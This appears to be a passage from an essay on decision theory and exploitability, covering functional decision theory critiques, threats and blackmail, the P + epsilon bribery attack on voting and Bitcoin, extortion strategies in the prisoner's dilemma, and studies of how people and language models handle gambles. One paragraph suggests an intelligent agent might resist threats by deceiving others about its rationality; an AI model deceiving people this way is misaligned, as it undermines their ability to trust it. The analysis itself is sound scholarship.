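A functional decision theorist sometimes takes both boxes even when the predictor is accurate. Suppose 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor goes only by eye colour. The predictor is then usually right about blue-eyed people, but her prediction doesn't depend on how any particular one of them reasons. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concludes that a blue-eyed functional decision theorist should take both boxes.

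The theory is unfinished. If a function in fact returns "refuse", then supposing that it returns "pay" is mathematically impossible, like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 has a different answer. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical referee's report on an earlier draft by Yudkowsky and Soares, explains that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption. Supposing that a function returns "take both boxes" when it doesn't would therefore imply that box B is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. Levinstein and Soares admit that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, or of how similar two functions must be to count as linked. The right answers seem clear in simple cases, but the general definition that Soares and Fallenstein were looking for in 2015 was still missing in 2020.

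### Accepting a certain loss

A more direct objection is that functional decision theory sometimes recommends an option that the agent knows to be disastrous. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and she makes this prediction wrongly for 0.09 percent of agents that would refuse. Paying therefore costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900 on average, so the functional decision theorist refuses. An agent she has wrongly predicted would pay knows that the program is running and that $1,000 would stop it, but it still refuses and loses $1,000,000.

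The referee thinks this is insane, even if the demand is only $1 and the agent will never be in such a situation again. A person already facing blackmail can't choose not to face it.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes the same point with a case in which you must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in the left box, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because she simulated you and predicted that you would take the right box. You know that you will never meet a predictor again. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box and burn to death, because if your decision function returned "left", the simulation would have returned it too, there would be no bomb, and you would save $100. MacAskill argues that when an agent knows for certain what each option will lead to, it should choose the one with the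 best result.

Defenders reply that hardly anyone who follows the theory would ever see the bomb, because the predictor is almost always right. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* traces much of the criticism to a misunderstanding of subjunctive dependence. Taking the left box can be better on average if one judges policies before the prediction. But that average includes everyone who never sees a bomb, and the person looking at one isn't among them. The referee's diagnosis seems right: which agent does better depends on whether one counts everyone who follows a rule or only those already in trouble. Functional decision theory protects an agent from people who would otherwise profit from predicting it, but occasionally leads it into a disaster it can see coming.

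### Accurate beliefs and choice

The victims of these schemes have the facts right. A causal decision theorist knows that whichever box it buys has only a one-in-four chance of containing money, and an evidential decision theorist that pays after receiving the infallible predictor's letter is right that its house has no termites. Their mistake, if they make one, is in how they imagine choosing differently. The causal decision theorist keeps the seller's prediction fixed, although it would probably have been different. The evidential decision theorist lets the termites vary with its payment, which has no effect on them. Learning more about boxes or houses won't settle what an agent should keep fixed, and the two theories differ on it.

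Intelligence can still help somewhat, because a buyer that out-thinks the seller is harder to predict. But the buyer has to make the seller's predictions no better than guesses, since even 51 percent accuracy is enough for her to profit. Calculating accurately can also make an agent easier to predict, because anyone who knows its rule and its inputs can repeat the calculation. By contrast, a clumsy buyer whose hand slipped at random to the other box half the time would make 50 cents on average.

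A very capable agent might never notice such a weakness. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, proposes that a highly intelligent system could keep a flawed decision rule indefinitely if the flaw rarely did harm in ordinary situations. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the causal decision theorist well, since few everyday choices involve anyone who has predicted them. The rarity of harm offers little protection once other people know about the flaw. Newcomb's predictor gives money away, so few people have a reason to imitate her, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who can profit from a causal decision theorist has an incentive to set up the boxes.

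## Threats, bribes and extortion against an agent known to optimize

The seller of boxes had to predict which box her customer would choose. A robber only has to know that his victim will hand over money to avoid something worse, and anyone can predict this of an agent that always takes the best option it has left. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes several ways to profit from such an agent.

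The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that being plainly and unalterably rational is not always an advantage in a conflict. People could escape extortion by drugging their own brains, moving somewhere out of reach, having a court impound their assets or breaking the hand they use to write checks. Good information can be a handicap too, because a threat doesn't influence someone who never hears it. Schelling had been told that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate a careless attitude to injury, which makes them harder to discipline and better at coercing others.

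Most of these remedies leave the decision rule unchanged. A person whose assets a court has impounded still chooses the best available option, but can no longer pay. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, which made paying less attractive. A secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, so nobody can usefully threaten them. The drug instead suspends the decision rule.

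In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit told a story whose narrator resists a threat by making himself irrational. An armed robber threatens to kill the narrator's children unless he opens his safe, which holds gold. If the narrator opens it, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, so that they can't describe his car to the police. If the narrator refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious. So the narrator takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children he loves, and under torture he asks for more. Threats can no longer get the safe open, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive. The narrator might hurt someone while drugged, but he considers this a much smaller risk.

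The drug works only because the robber can see its effects. A sane victim who could act mad convincingly would be just as safe, so an intelligent agent might protect itself by deception. This is harder for an agent whose rule is public, such as a computer program whose code anyone can read.

### The threatener's calculation

Parfit separated threats from warnings. Carrying out a warning would be bad for the listener but not for the speaker, while carrying out a threat would be bad for both. A threat is therefore costly when it fails, as Schelling pointed out, whereas a promise is costly when it succeeds. Before making a threat, someone who intends to go through with it should compare two quantities:

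Chance that the victim yields × gain from the victim's yielding

Chance that the victim refuses × cost of carrying out the threat

Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000. He has committed himself to doing $10,000 of damage if the victim refuses, which would cost him $4,000. If the victim yields with probability *q*, the threat is worth this much to him:

*q* × 1,000 − (1 − *q*) × 4,000

The blackmailer expects to profit if *q*, the probability that the agent yields, is greater than 80 percent. An agent that picks the best available option will yield, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $10,000, so the blackmailer expects to gain $1,000. If he knows that the agent will refuse, he expects to lose $4,000 and makes no threat.

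Better credences would help the agent against a bluffer. Once the victim has refused, the blackmailer has no reason to spend $4,000 on revenge, so he has to convince the victim in advance that he would do it. (Yudkowsky's mugger doesn't need to, because the size of his threat makes up for its lack of credibility.) Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to convince the victim. The blackmailer can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. A good judge of character may see through the last two. But if the blackmailer really has bound himself, an accurate estimate only confirms that the agent should pay.

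An agent might hope to discourage blackmailers by refusing some of the time. In this example, refusing just over 20 percent of threats would make them unprofitable. But Schelling showed that a threatener who is worried about failure can threaten a *chance* of harm instead. If the blackmailer commits himself to a lottery with slightly more than a one-in-ten chance of doing the damage, refusing costs the agent slightly more than $1,000 on average, so paying is still the better option. A refusal now costs the blackmailer only about $400 on average. His expected gains are:

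| Chance that the agent refuses | Certain damage | One-in-ten chance of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 percent | $500 | $860 |
| 20 percent | $0 | $720 |
| 50 percent | −$1,500 | $300 |
| 75 percent | −$2,750 | −$50 |

The agent has to refuse more than 71 percent of the time to make the smaller threat unprofitable. This figure assumes, as Schelling's model does, that refusals are no more common when the threat is smaller. Schelling thought this assumption reasonable if refusals come from failures of communication, but less so if people vary in how much they fear the punishment.

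A threatener doesn't need an actual lottery to do this. Schelling imagines a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver can't plausibly threaten to crash the car on purpose, but he can floor the accelerator and refuse to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The speed creates a risk of death that neither of them fully controls, and the hitchhiker can end it only by giving in.

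### Policies of refusal

A calculating blackmailer has no reason to threaten an agent known to always refuse. As long as this policy deters threats, the agent loses nothing by it, because it never has to carry it out. Functional decision theory can recommend such a policy, as it did for the termite letter, but a causal decision theorist that has already received a threat takes the threat as given and pays. It could have avoided this by committing itself to refuse before the threat arrived, if it had a way to do so.

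A policy of refusing to pay works only against people who respond to it. Suppose 100 people could blackmail the agent on the terms above. If its policy is to pay, all of them make the demand, and it loses $100,000. If its policy is to refuse, only those who disregard the policy threaten it, and each of them costs it $10,000. Refusing is therefore cheaper if fewer than ten of the hundred threaten it anyway.

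Some people might still threaten an agent whose policy is to refuse, because they have misjudged it or committed themselves before learning of its policy. Schelling warns that if the victim has committed to refusing but doesn't make this known before the threatener commits too, both are certain to get the worst outcome.

Parfit also tells a story about two people on an island, one of whom has a bomb that could destroy it. The bomb's owner has visibly made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and he uses this to force the other to work for him. The victim then makes himself, just as visibly, into someone who always ignores threats, and the forced labour ends. But one day the bomb's owner forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die.

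In Parfit's view, it was rational for the victim to become someone who ignores threats, but not to ignore the threat over the coconut. Becoming such a person almost certainly ended his slavery, at a small risk, while ignoring that threat was disastrous for him and better for no one. The same disagreement arises over the bomb in MacAskill's box, but this case doesn't require a predictor.

Parfit also remarks that the bomb's owner was foolish not to announce beforehand that he would ignore any such change in his victim. If he had announced this and been believed, becoming a person who ignores threats would have been suicidal. A policy of refusal is therefore most useful to an agent that adopts it before anyone else commits. When both sides can commit, the threatener's calculation does not guarantee that the refuser will come out ahead.

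Intelligence helps an agent apply a policy of not giving in to threats, because the agent has to tell threats from warnings. To do that, it needs to work out what the sender would do if nobody ever gave in, which requires knowing the sender's motives and what the sender would lose by following through. For example, an electricity company loses nothing by cutting off customers who don't pay, so an agent that treats the company's letter as blackmail will have its electricity cut off.

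### A bribe that nobody has to pay

A promise is normally costly when it succeeds. In January 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, described a promise that avoids this cost, and credited it to Andrew Miller. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together without a central authority. Such a system sometimes needs a fact about the outside world. SchellingCoin, a scheme named after Schelling, would let users vote on whether a claim is true (1) or false (0), and pay a reward *P* to everyone who votes with the majority. Users who expect the others to vote truthfully then have a reason to do the same.

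Suppose the claim is false. In the scheme that Buterin (2015) sets out in *The P + epsilon Attack*, a briber wants the answer to be 1. He promises that if the majority votes 0, he will pay *P* + ε to everyone who voted 1, where ε (epsilon) is a small extra amount. If the majority votes 1, he will pay nothing. With *P* at $100 and ε at $1, a voter receives:

| | Majority votes 0 | Majority votes 1 |
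|---|---|---|
| Voting 0 | $100 | $0 |
| Voting 1 without the bribe | $0 | $100 |
| Voting 1 with the bribe | $101 | $100 |

With the bribe, voting 1 pays better whatever the majority does, which makes it what game theorists call a *dominant* strategy. (A voter who casts the deciding vote gets $100 either way.) Let *p* be a voter's credence that the majority will vote 0. Then:

Voting 0: *p* × 100

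Voting 1: *p* × 101 + (1 − *p*) × 100 = 100 + *p*

So every voter who wants the most money votes 1. The majority votes 1, and the briber owes nothing.

A voter who is sure the attack will fail votes 1 to collect the bribe, and one who is sure it will succeed votes 1 to be in the majority. More accurate beliefs about the outcome would change the reason for the vote but not the vote. Understanding the whole plan doesn't help either, because a voter who knows that the briber will never pay also knows that voting 0 will earn nothing.

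The briber has to convince voters that he will pay. Buterin suggests this could be done by using a contract that pays automatically, staking the briber's reputation or hiring a trusted middleman. The briber also needs enough money to keep his promise, because if 499 of 1,000 voters voted 1 and lost, he would owe them a total of $50,399.

The voters lose no money directly, since each receives the same $100 they would have received for telling the truth. The loss falls on whoever relied on the answer. Voters who own some of the currency may share that loss, but one vote rarely decides the result, so this gives each of them little reason to tell the truth.

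### When such promises are free

The trick also works outside voting. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who can't change the rules of a game or punish anyone, but can promise payments that depend on what the players do. In its first example, the promises are helpful. Two players each choose a fast or a slow machine. A player alone on the fast machine gets 6, and a player alone on the slow one gets 4. If they choose the same machine, each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The outsider promises the first player 10 if both choose the fast machine and promises the second player 10 if both choose the slow one.

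The first player now does better on the fast machine whatever the second does (13 rather than 4, or 6 rather than 2), and the second does better on the slow machine whatever the first does (4 rather than 3, or 12 rather than 6). They therefore choose different machines, and the outsider pays nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest price of an outcome in a finite game is:

the sum, over all players, of the most that each could gain by switching alone

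If no player could gain by switching alone, the outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, and its price to a briber is zero. In the voting game, everyone voting 0 and everyone voting 1 are both equilibria, so a briber can have either for free. An outcome that isn't an equilibrium costs something. In an example published by the Ethereum Foundation (2016), a briber has to pay 6 to shift two players away from their equilibrium.

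The theorem assumes that the outsider can see what the players did and that they believe he will pay. Its only assumption about how the players decide is that they avoid dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Monderer and Tennenholtz consider this rational under any reasonable definition. To be immune to the outsider's bribes, an agent would sometimes have to choose an option that pays less money whatever the others do.

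Buterin applied the same reasoning to Bitcoin. Computers called miners compete to extend Bitcoin's record of transactions. If the record splits into two branches, miners earn a reward, which Buterin put at 25 bitcoins, only for work on the winning branch. An attacker who has spent some coins can start a rival branch on which he never spent them, and promise that if it loses, he will pay 25.01 bitcoins to everyone who worked on it. Working on his branch becomes the dominant strategy, so it wins and again he owes nothing. Buterin concluded that, in some sense, this design had almost no margin of security against bribery. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), he made the broader point that systems like this can be safe against small attackers, but that an attack costs nothing once the attacker is big enough to succeed.

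Miners who own expensive equipment may have more to lose than voters do if an attack destroys confidence in the currency. But Newman (2023) argues in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that bribing them can cost less than their expected loss from a successful attack. The attacker can make each miner's choice barely affect whether the attack succeeds, and a small miner bears only a small part of the damage.

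### Defences against the free bribe

One defence Buterin considers is to let each round of voting decide who deserved the reward in the previous one. An attacker would then have to corrupt every later round too, so the sum he must be able to promise would have no limit. But he could pick one round in the distant future and actually pay everyone *P* + ε for it, whoever won. Voters in the round before would expect this and vote as he wanted, and so would voters in each earlier round, back to the present. Corrupting thousands of rounds would cost him little more than corrupting one. The sum he has to promise is also finite in practice, because people care less about payments further in the future.

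Paul Sztorc, who designed a related voting system, proposed a simpler defense in which voters put down a large deposit and the minority loses more of it the closer the vote is. A bribe then has to be larger than the deposit, not just the reward. The attack still works, and still costs nothing if it succeeds, but the briber has to prove he could pay a much larger sum. Buterin thought people might be comfortable assuming that nobody that rich would attack.

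Voters could also try to make the briber pay and still lose. If 510 of the 1,000 voters vote 0 and 490 vote 1, the truth wins and the briber has to pay $101 to each of the 490. This strategy works even better if the system divides a fixed pot among the majority. With a pot of $100,000, each of the 510 honest voters would get about $196, so none of them would envy the 490. But the briber can raise his promise to $200, which is more than an honest voter could receive while nearly half vote dishonestly. Each voter then does better by always voting 1 than by voting 1 only 49 percent of the time, so everybody switches and the briber wins without paying.

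Functional decision theorists who knew that they all reasoned alike might be able to keep to such a plan. In the original version of the game, each could vote 1 with 45 percent probability. Most of a large group would then vote 0, and the briber would have to pay those who voted 1. None of them could expect to gain by always voting 1, because the others would reason the same way and do the same. Strangers who reason differently couldn't rely on the others to match their choice.

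A defender could copy the briber and promise $101 to everyone who votes 0 and loses. Voters would then earn more in the minority, so unless they were unanimous, either the briber or the defender would have to pay. Buterin noted that Bitcoin had survived despite its weakness, and suggested that enough miners might be altruistic to make an attacker doubt he would succeed. In that case, miners who don't simply maximize their income protect the system.

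### Extortion in a repeated game

An extortioner can also work without announcing a threat or promise, through the way it plays the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round. By Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, an outsider would have to give each player 2 points, 4 in total, to bring it about.

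When the same players meet again and again, each can respond to what the other did before, and cooperation becomes possible. Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved otherwise. One of their extortioners looks only at the previous round and cooperates with these probabilities:

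- 11/13 if both players cooperated
- 1/2 if only she cooperated
- 7/26 if only her opponent cooperated
- 0 if both defected

In a long game, the points she averages above 1 (the score for mutual defection) are three times those that her opponent averages above 1, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson prove this with determinants, but a table also shows why it works:

| Previous round | Her points above 1 | Opponent's points above 1 | Hers minus three times the opponent's | Chance that she cooperates next |
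|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column, divided by 26, gives the chance that she changes her move. In the first two rows she has just cooperated, and the negative numbers give her chance of switching to defection. In the last two she has just defected, and the numbers give her chance of switching back. Over a long game, she must switch back about as often as she switches away, so the fourth column averages zero. Her average score must therefore exceed 1 by three times as much as her opponent's does.

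The opponent can raise its own score only by raising hers three times as much:

| What the opponent does | Opponent's average score | Extortioner's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

An opponent maximizing its own score therefore always cooperates. The extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the opponent averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, points per round.

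Learning the extortioner's exact strategy would only make the opponent surer that it should always cooperate. A longer memory wouldn't help either. Press and Dyson prove that, against a player who remembers only the last round, every strategy with a longer memory gives the same scores as some strategy that also remembers only the last round. They also simulated an extortioner that demanded five times its opponent's surplus. The opponent began by always defecting and improved its own score in small steps. In all ten plotted runs, it ended up cooperating fully and scored about 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens, but their other simulations had the same result.

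As the extortioner demands a larger multiple, her best possible score approaches 4.33, but her opponent's falls towards 1, so the opponent has almost no reason to cooperate. Two extortioners who meet end up defecting against each other and score 1 each.

An opponent that realizes the extortioner can change her strategy might do better by refusing to cooperate, at a cost to both, until she offers fairer terms. She has a reason to offer them, since mutual cooperation would give her 3 points a round instead of 1. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They note that resisting her is useless if she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention.

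### People who punish extortion

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, a later reanalysis of the data, each point in the usual version of the game was worth 10 cents, so mutual cooperation paid €0.30 a round.

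Two of the four programs were extortionate. The stronger one claimed three times the student's surplus over mutual defection, the same share as in the worked example, and the milder one claimed one and a half times. The other two programs were generous: they also rewarded cooperation, but never earned more on average than the student did. If the students had always cooperated, extortion would have been the most profitable approach. The results were the reverse:

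| Program | Students | Program's income per round if the student always cooperated | Program's actual income per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | About €0.37 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | About €0.33 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.30 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.30 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students who played them, but those students cooperated in only 34.2 percent of rounds, compared with 67.7 percent for students who faced a generous program. A third of the students facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds, while only one of the 30 facing a generous program never did.

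Against the stronger extortioner, cooperating 10 percent less often lowered a student's income by €0.011 a round and the program's by €0.029. These students earned about €0.13 a round but could have earned about €0.19 by always cooperating.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment by people who care about fairness. They doubt that the students were just slow to learn, because the generous programs were as hard to work out and offered a similar reward for cooperating. More than half the students also said that concern for equality influenced them. But the students could have behaved this way without noticing the extortion. They cooperated 81.1 percent of the time after the program cooperated and 22.0 percent of the time after it defected. The generous programs began by cooperating and sometimes forgave a defection, while the extortionate ones began by defecting and never cooperated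 after both sides had defected. A person who usually repeats the other side's last move would cooperate more with the generous programs without thinking about fairness.

Whatever the students' reasons, their behaviour worked like a policy of refusing threats. No student could gain by punishing a program that never changed its strategy. But anyone choosing a program to play against people like these students would do better with a generous one, since the generous programs earned over 18 percent more. The students who held back gave up some of their own payoff to create a deterrent that could only benefit people who played later.

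Other experiments suggest that this deterrent is not always strong enough. Wang, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) that extortion can be more profitable than generosity. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people playing each other do try to extort, but they succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempt ended cooperation. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* gave some players more power than others. In one version of its game, powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for those who didn't, and the extortioners' partners earned only 16.1 cents.

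Even an extortioner who could change course may keep extorting. In the experiment behind *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less than generous ones until a €10 bonus made up the difference. Their partners often defected in response, even though this lowered their own earnings, but the extortioners were no more willing to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30.

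## What people and language models do

The students in Hilbe and colleagues' study resisted extortionate programs that a perfect maximizer would have given in to. Choosing by expected value is therefore different from being hard to exploit, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. Most experiments measure only the first. Researchers offer a person or a language model (a program such as ChatGPT, trained on large amounts of text) a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, and record how often the subject picks the option with the higher expected value, here meaning the average payoff in money.

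### Reflective people gamble more

In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) measured people's ability with three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer like this, so the score depends on the habit of checking as well as on arithmetic.

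Over 26 months from January 2003, 3,428 people took the test. Most were students at American universities, who received $8 for filling in a 45-minute questionnaire. A third of the participants solved none of the puzzles, and 17 percent solved all three. Many also chose between sure amounts and gambles, and these two groups chose quite differently:

| Sure option | Gamble | Average result of gamble | Low scorers who gambled | High scorers who gambled |
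|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain $500 | 15% chance of $1,000,000 | $150,000 | 31% | 60% |
| Gain $100 | 75% chance of $200 | $150 | 19% | 38% |
| Gain $100 | 3% chance of $7,000 | $210 | 8% | 21% |
| Gain $60 | 1% chance of $5,000 | $50 | 19% | 32% |
| Lose $100 | 3% chance of losing $7,000 | −$210 | 63% | 28% |

In four of the five rows, the high scorers come closer to maximizing expected value, but they still fall far short of it. Forty percent of them turned down a gamble worth $150,000 on average for a sure $500, and 62 percent preferred $100 to a three-in-four chance of $200. The usual explanation is that extra money matters less to people the more they have. Frederick points out that this doesn't explain the choice in the $200 gamble, because $100 is a small part of a person's wealth.

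The $5,000 gamble is the exception, because high scorers took it more often even though it is worth less on average than the sure $60. The difference on that question alone could be due to chance. But across five gambles that were worth less on average than the sure amount, high scorers gambled 31 percent of the time and low scorers 19 percent, a statistically significant difference. So people with higher ability seem to be more willing to take risks, as well as better at arithmetic.

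The two 3 percent gambles resemble a mugger's promise and a mugger's threat. High scorers were more willing than low scorers to give up $100 for a small chance of a large gain. They were also more willing to lose $100 for certain to avoid a small chance of a large loss (72 percent did so, compared with 37 percent of low scorers). Alexander would predict both results. But these gambles were good value at the stated odds, and only 57 to 139 people in each group answered these questions. The longest odds on the questionnaire were 1 in 100, while Pascal gave his mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion, so these answers don't show how reflective people respond to odds as long as Pascal's.

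The overall relationship is also modest. Test scores correlated at 0.22 with taking gambles that expected value favours, so they account for about 5 percent of the variation between people. Two-thirds of the high scorers were men, and men gambled more. The test still predicted risk-taking among men and women separately, and on the questions Frederick picked out, it mattered about as much as sex did.

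*Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar pattern in a more representative sample. About 1,000 German adults took two tests of cognitive ability and made choices with real money at stake. An earlier version of the paper (Falk, Dohmen and colleagues, 2008) adds that the tests came from a widely used IQ test and that the interviews took place in people's homes. People with lower ability were more risk-averse, even after the researchers allowed for education, income and limits on borrowing. Most people are more cautious than they would be if they maximized expected value, so less caution usually brings their choices closer to that standard.

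This evidence doesn't show that thinking harder about a gamble makes a person take it. *Intuitive Risk Aversion and Reflective Risk Taking in Gain-Framed Economic Games* reports two experiments that tried to change how people thought. One made some participants decide quickly and others slowly, and the other used pictures to put people in a more or less reflective frame of mind. Neither changed their choices, although people who scored higher on cognitive reflection again took more risks. The difference may therefore come from what reflective people are like or what they have learned, rather than how long they deliberate over a particular offer.

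### Biases that ability does not reduce

A manipulator can exploit biases without offering a gamble, by describing the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain (framing) or mentioning an irrelevant number before asking for an estimate (anchoring). In seven studies reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found no correlation between cognitive ability and many biases, including these two and the conjunction effect, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

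According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, several classic biases are largely independent of intelligence in between-subjects designs, where each person sees only one version of a question. Someone who saw both versions could notice that they were equivalent and answer consistently, and a more able person might be more likely to notice. But a salesman or swindler shows his customer only one version, so the between-subjects result is the relevant one for exploitation. It suggests that ability offers little protection from these particular tricks.

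Intelligence and rationality still seem to be related. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, cite several studies in which measures of rationality correlate positively with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Much of the contrary evidence also comes from university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population, which makes correlations harder to detect. Intelligence seems to help people with problems they recognize as problems, but much less when nothing in the situation prompts them to check.

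### Reasoning models and expected value

Language models allow a more direct test of calculation, because researchers can compare a model that works through a problem before answering with a similar one that doesn't. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the gambles involved gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. Then they calculated how closely each pattern of choices matched that of an imaginary agent that always picks the higher expected payoff:

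| Who chose | Correlation with the expected-payoff maximizer |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.86 to 1 |
| Conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5) | Below 0.5 |
| People | 0.14 |

The figure for people is probably lower than it would be for everyday choices, because Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles and picked ones on which people tend to depart from expected value. The gap between the conversational and reasoning models is more informative. Ge and colleagues compared open models that differed mainly in their training and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was an important cause of the gap. For example, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models.

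Reordering the options or presenting gains as losses also affected the reasoning models less. The conversational models were very sensitive to both changes, more so than the human participants. All the models moved away from expected value when given a list of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, but the reasoning models moved much less.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, reached a similar conclusion by testing models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, models more often satisfied the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity and independence. Qwen3-4B, a small model they studied in detail, took nearly every gamble worth more than the sure amount and refused nearly every gamble worth less. But when one option had known odds of 50 percent and the other had unknown odds, the model strongly preferred the known odds,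 even though both options had the same expected value.

The most recent figures come from Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with sums of up to £12:

| Model | Took the gamble when it was worth more | Took the gamble when it was worth less |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 | 94.3 to 99.9% | 0.2 to 10.0% |
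| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

The ninth, GPT-4o mini, gambled more than half the time even when the gamble was worth less. People typically give a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain, but most of these models weighted the two almost equally.

When the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value, most of the models took the sure amount. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), OpenAI's o3 worked out that several options were equally good and, since it had to pick one, picked the one without risk, though nobody had told it to avoid risk. This kind of caution only breaks ties, so it offers no protection from a mugger, who can always make the offer worth more by promising another day of bliss.

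A model that accepts most favourable bets can also bet a lot. In the gambling task of *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), players guess which kind of box hides a coin and decide what share of their points to bet. Claude, DeepSeek and two GPT models scored at least as well as people and came closer to maximizing expected utility. DeepSeek and one of the GPT models bet around 90 percent of their points regardless of how likely their guess was to be right.

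### Bids for the St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game is a better test of how a model treats a tiny chance of an enormous prize than even-odds bets of a few pounds, because most of the game's expected value comes from prizes that almost nobody wins. People offer little to play it. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Hayden and Platt in which bids clustered near the smallest prizes. Hayden and Platt propose that people bid roughly the median payout rather than the average.

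Huang and colleagues asked 28 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for the most they would pay to play, with prizes starting at $2. Each model had to answer with a single number, in most cases with its reasoning mode switched off. The median bid was $10 or $20, depending on a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Only two or three models gave an infinite price, and most look as sensible as people do on this question.

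Small changes to the question contradicted this impression. When the game stopped after 20 tosses, almost every model bid $21, its exact expected value. A person who pays $21 loses money 15 times in 16, and $12 of the $21 comes from prizes that together occur once in 512 games. The models had therefore counted the rare prizes in full, although their low bids for the unlimited game had suggested otherwise.

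The two bids are also inconsistent, since on the same tosses the unlimited game never pays less than the shortened one. Based on those bids, a model that bids $10 for the unlimited game and $21 for the shortened one should be willing to pay up to $11 to exchange a ticket to the unlimited game for a ticket to the shortened one, which would lose it money however the coin landed.

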